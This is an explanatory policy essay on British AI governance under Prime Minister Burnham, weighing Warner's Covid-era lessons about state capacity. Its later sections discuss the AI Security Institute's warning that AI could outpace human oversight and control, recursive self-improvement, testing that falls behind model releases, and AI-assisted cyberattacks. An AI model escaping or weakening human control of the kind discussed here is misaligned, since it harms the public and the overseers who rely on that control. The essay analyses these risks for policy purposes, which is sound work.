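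These were the views of the Institute and the commission's chair and deputy chair, who did not ask the other commissioners to endorse them all. Some of the report is close to Warner's thinking. It criticised the "artificial separation" of policy, delivery and analytical teams, and proposed a joint analysis centre in the prime minister's department. But that department would also have had a team to track delivery, and Warner said in 2026 that he did not want another delivery unit. The Institute also wanted the centre to hand over any function that others could manage, which is an argument against bringing GDS back. It warned that reorganisations are disruptive, but thought this one was worthwhile.

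Burnham's reorganisation, announced after Warner gave the interview, only partly fits his advice. Moving AI policy to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet Office brings it closer to the prime minister, as Warner wanted. Science and innovation were to join the "newly expanded Department for Business, Innovation, Science, and Trade" (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*), alongside the officials responsible for business growth. But GDS moves to the culture department, which has no more control over other departments' budgets than DSIT had, so Warner's main objection to the earlier move applies equally to this one.

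## What Warner has said about AGI, AI progress and government ambition

Warner does not appear to have said publicly whether or when he expects AGI. He has praised the AI Security Institute and complained at least twice that the government's AI programmes are too small.

"The AI Safety Institute is superb," Warner told the business magazine Entrepreneur UK in a profile, *Future Tested First* (Cullen, 2025), using the name the institute had dropped that February. He thought the government was doing a good job too, but said "those are small-scale programmes" and wanted them to grow until they changed "the percentage the government spends". He didn't say what it was a percentage of. He may have wanted AI to take a larger share of the budget, or to change what government costs to run. He also gave no reason for admiring the institute, so his praise isn't evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI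 is.

In the same interview he called Britain "the clear leader" in AI outside the United States and China. He credited its universities, its start-ups and above all DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London. But Google owns DeepMind, so the laboratory adds to the country's expertise but little to the state's, which is what Warner usually worries about.

His comments on AI progress mostly concern his own line of work. He told Government Transformation that better tools would bring a shift from "mastering the complicated to understanding more complex problems". His example of a complex problem was the movement of a flock, where each bird's flight depends on the others, so studying one bird alone explains little. He thinks human behaviour is like this and that AI will transform the social sciences. He was modest about forecasting, and admitted that in 18th-century England he would not have predicted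 the railways. He told Cullen that AI would take over many small decisions so that people could concentrate on the big ones. These comments describe what Electric Twin sells and are not a forecast of how capable AI will become.

The sales pitch may also have influenced how he remembers Covid. He told Cullen that the government "fell down" on understanding human behaviour, which his company simulates, but in his earlier evidence to the inquiry he had named economic modelling as the biggest absence. Both could have been serious gaps.

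### Millions against billions

Warner made his fullest case for ambition in the July 2026 interview. He said people should support all the government's AI initiatives, because very good people were working on them, while also pushing for more. He repeated a saying he had once heard, "you don't jump a chasm in two leaps." Google, Facebook and Microsoft were spending billions, he said, so a government spending millions should ask whether that was ambitious enough.

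He named no programme or sum, and the answer depends on what the money is for. The companies spend most of their billions on chips and data centres to train models and run them for customers, and they hope to earn the money back. A government that wanted to train its own frontier model would face something like Warner's chasm. It would need enormous computing power before the model was any good, and few people would use a national model well behind the ones they could already rent, so half the money might buy almost nothing.

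Testing other people's models is different, because each extra tester can find something useful. Using AI in public services is different too. The statute-book tool took one engineer, and the Number 10 Innovation Fellowship began as a small pilot. Warner's own record is a series of small steps. He made a better argument in the same interview when he said he didn't think the government had "built on the 10DS success sufficiently". There he accepted that a small start can work and blamed the government for being slow to expand it.

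Recent British figures are larger than "millions" might suggest, but still small for a state. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported that the latest Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The institute will get only part of the money, perhaps a small part. Even the full £700 million is less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the British state's annual spending, which is well over £1 trillion. The £700 million leaves out computing power and most of what departments spend on their own AI tools. Still, comparing AI with the state's other spending is more informative than comparing the state with Google, because ministers have to choose between funding AI and funding services such as hospitals.

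A government can also deliver its plans but aim too low. In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published an action plan for using AI to help the economy. A year later an audit found that officials had delivered 75 per cent of its proposals, according to The Spectator's *Is Keir Starmer prepared for the AI-pocalypse?* (2026). That is a rare success in Whitehall. Either the officials were unusually good or the plan was not very ambitious, and Warner's question is about the second possibility.

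Ministers and their advisers disagree about whether Britain should build more of its own AI. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary under Starmer, described countries that want to make everything themselves, from energy and chips to models and applications, but said in her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that sovereignty over AI did not mean trying to "go it alone". But George Williamson, who runs the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thinks the country needs its own AI because foreigners could cut off theirs, Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned the same month that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer", according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

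The council's phrase is in tension with Warner's hope that government will become an intelligent customer, because a buyer can understand a product perfectly and still lose access to it. In-house experts could tell ministers how dependent they were and help them switch suppliers or run models that anyone can download, but they could not produce a replacement for the best foreign models. If ministers decided they needed one, Warner's comparison with the technology companies would become fair. It would also be an argument against trying, because models go out of date quickly and Britain would have to match the companies' spending repeatedly.

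### The AI Security Institute as a test case

The institute is a good test of Warner's theory of government, though he has not used it as one himself. Of the things he asks for, it has the specialists and, lately, the prime minister's attention, but very little authority.

The institute recruited from the industry it was meant to study, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also survived a change of governing party, which many small units do not, and The Spectator reported that Starmer "poured resources" into it. This counts against Warner's gloomier prediction that Covid would be the high point of the government's use of science and data. The Covid-19 Taskforce's successor shrank, but the institute shows that ministers can build and keep a technical team when they care about the subject.

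The team also has access to the prime minister. On 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them if the current course continues. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence that these will be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day Burnham read their main conclusion to a committee of MPs, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

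This is close to the kind of advice Warner wanted during the pandemic. The directors gave a judgement in plain words and said how sure they were of it. They wrote from inside DSIT, the department Warner had dismissed for its lack of levers, so a team in a weak department can evidently be heard if the prime minister wants to listen. The letter's effect is less clear. Burnham had telephoned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter was dated and had also been talking to the institute, so it may have confirmed a decision he was already making.

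The institute has no power to compel the companies. When the government launched it in 2023, ministers said it would not be a regulator. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and in mid-2026 the commentator Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging Burnham to keep that promise. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models. The bill he promised that day would tighten cyber security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but he announced no law that would make developers hand over models for testing.

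In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) wrote in October that the institute was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. A company that cooperates by choice may show testers more than any law would require, and may become more guarded if the testers gain the power to block its products. But a company can withdraw voluntary access, and it has most reason to do so when the testers are about to find something serious. Warner has not said that the institute lacks levers, but he would have to if he judged it as he judged GDS.

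### Does the lesson of Covid carry over?

Companies now use AI to do much of the work of building better AI. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, describes AI agents that write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. On some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If AI did all of this without human help, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. The institute wrote in its letter that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

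Recursive self-improvement differs from AGI. A system might automate AI research while remaining poor at much other intellectual work, although it could then help build one without those weaknesses.

The strongest reason to apply Warner's account of the pandemic to AI is that governments misjudge fast growth. Even a small error in estimating it can leave a government with none of the time it thought it had. In March 2020, officials wrongly thought that cases of the virus were doubling every seven days, which would mean fourfold growth in a fortnight. If cases double every three days, they grow about 25-fold in the same period.

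AI research could produce a similar surprise if each improvement speeds up the research that leads to the next. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total levels off at twice the first. If each is a tenth larger than the one before, progress keeps accelerating until a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments slows it. The tipping point between the two resembles an R of one in an epidemic. In 2020 scientists could estimate R from cases and deaths, but AI research has no comparably good measure. The institute says that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

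Faster progress would also make testing less useful. Suppose testers need three months to examine a new model. If a company produces one model a year, the government has results on the newest model for nine months out of twelve. If the company produces one every three months, each set of results arrives just as the next model does, so ministers always have to rely on results for the previous model. The institute warns more generally in its primer that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures. Testers hired after the speed-up began might arrive too late to help, as the Treasury's data specialists did in the pandemic.

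Outside testers also face something like the government's problem in September 2020, when it could count infections but not locate their source. They can see that a new model is better than the old one, but can't easily tell how much of the gain came from AI doing the research and how much from extra computing power. The split between the two affects how AI is likely to develop, and the companies have most of the records needed to measure it.

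That points to a serious weakness in the comparison. In 2020 the scientists the government needed already sat on SAGE, and the state ran the infection survey and the hospitals. With AI, private firms own the models and employ many of the people who understand them. After Covid, Warner wanted civil servants to be moved more quickly to urgent problems, but that would not give the government the models or those people. When Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, he asked what they were seeing in their own research. As Warner would say, he needed people on his own side who could judge the answers, but he also needed a right to see the evidence, which better staffing does not provide.

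Feedback on preparations for AGI is also weaker. Covid exposed bad decisions within weeks, but a government that has prepared badly for AGI looks much like one that has prepared well until something goes wrong. Cyberattacks are a partial exception. An attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November forced services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Ministers can see and learn from failures like these, but a well-defended pensions department would be little evidence that anyone could control a far more capable system.

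The two problems also differ in how much anyone knows about solving them. By mid-March 2020 Warner and his colleagues could name a better policy, suppression, and the government had the power to order it. The institute's directors know of no reliable evidence that existing safety methods will be good enough for much stronger AI. A better-staffed Whitehall might only find out sooner that it had no good options. That would still be useful, because slowing development might be one of the options, but Britain could not do it alone when most of the leading companies are abroad. So Warner's lesson applies well to preparation, where the government can hire people and gather evidence before it needs them, but much less well to controlling AI.

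### How seriously the government takes AGI

AI seems to have been a low priority for Burnham when he was preparing for office. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, described interest in using AI to reinvent public services and in spreading its benefits beyond London, and asked whether the "not a priority" policy would survive an AI shock. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that British lawmakers worried about AGI were campaigning for the government to formally recognise AI as a security threat. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading the campaign with the campaign group ControlAI. Fortune said AGI could be as little as three years away.

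Not all ministers welcomed this mood. On 1 October the AI minister complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said the government had to find a middle ground between that and "boomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Two months later Burnham, the prime minister, warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He added that it was not "all doom", so the two positions were probably compatible, but the government's emphasis had plainly shifted. He called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July.

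Burnham's warning was about recursive self-improvement and human control, and his office's announcement did not mention AGI by name. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". Under its principles, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts could check their work. The public should also be able to trust that AI served good ends and stayed out of the hands of bad actors. The G20's leaders do not meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

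The Spectator's article in February said that a government which really believed in AGI would treat it as a national emergency. Burnham's government does not yet meet this stricter test. During Covid the state closed businesses by law and moved staff and money under emergency arrangements. In November 2026 Burnham did something like that for cyber security, with an urgent investigation into the pensions attack and a rapid review of every department's defences. His response to AI that might escape human control was a committee, a request to the companies and a negotiation.

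This can reasonably be defended, because the institute's directors say they are highly uncertain, and a prime minister who declared an emergency over a risk whose timing nobody can predict would soon struggle to justify the cost. But some preparations cost little and take a long time, such as recruiting specialists, passing a law on access to models and deciding in advance who would act on a bad test result. Exercise Nimbus skipped the equivalent stage of preparation for Covid.
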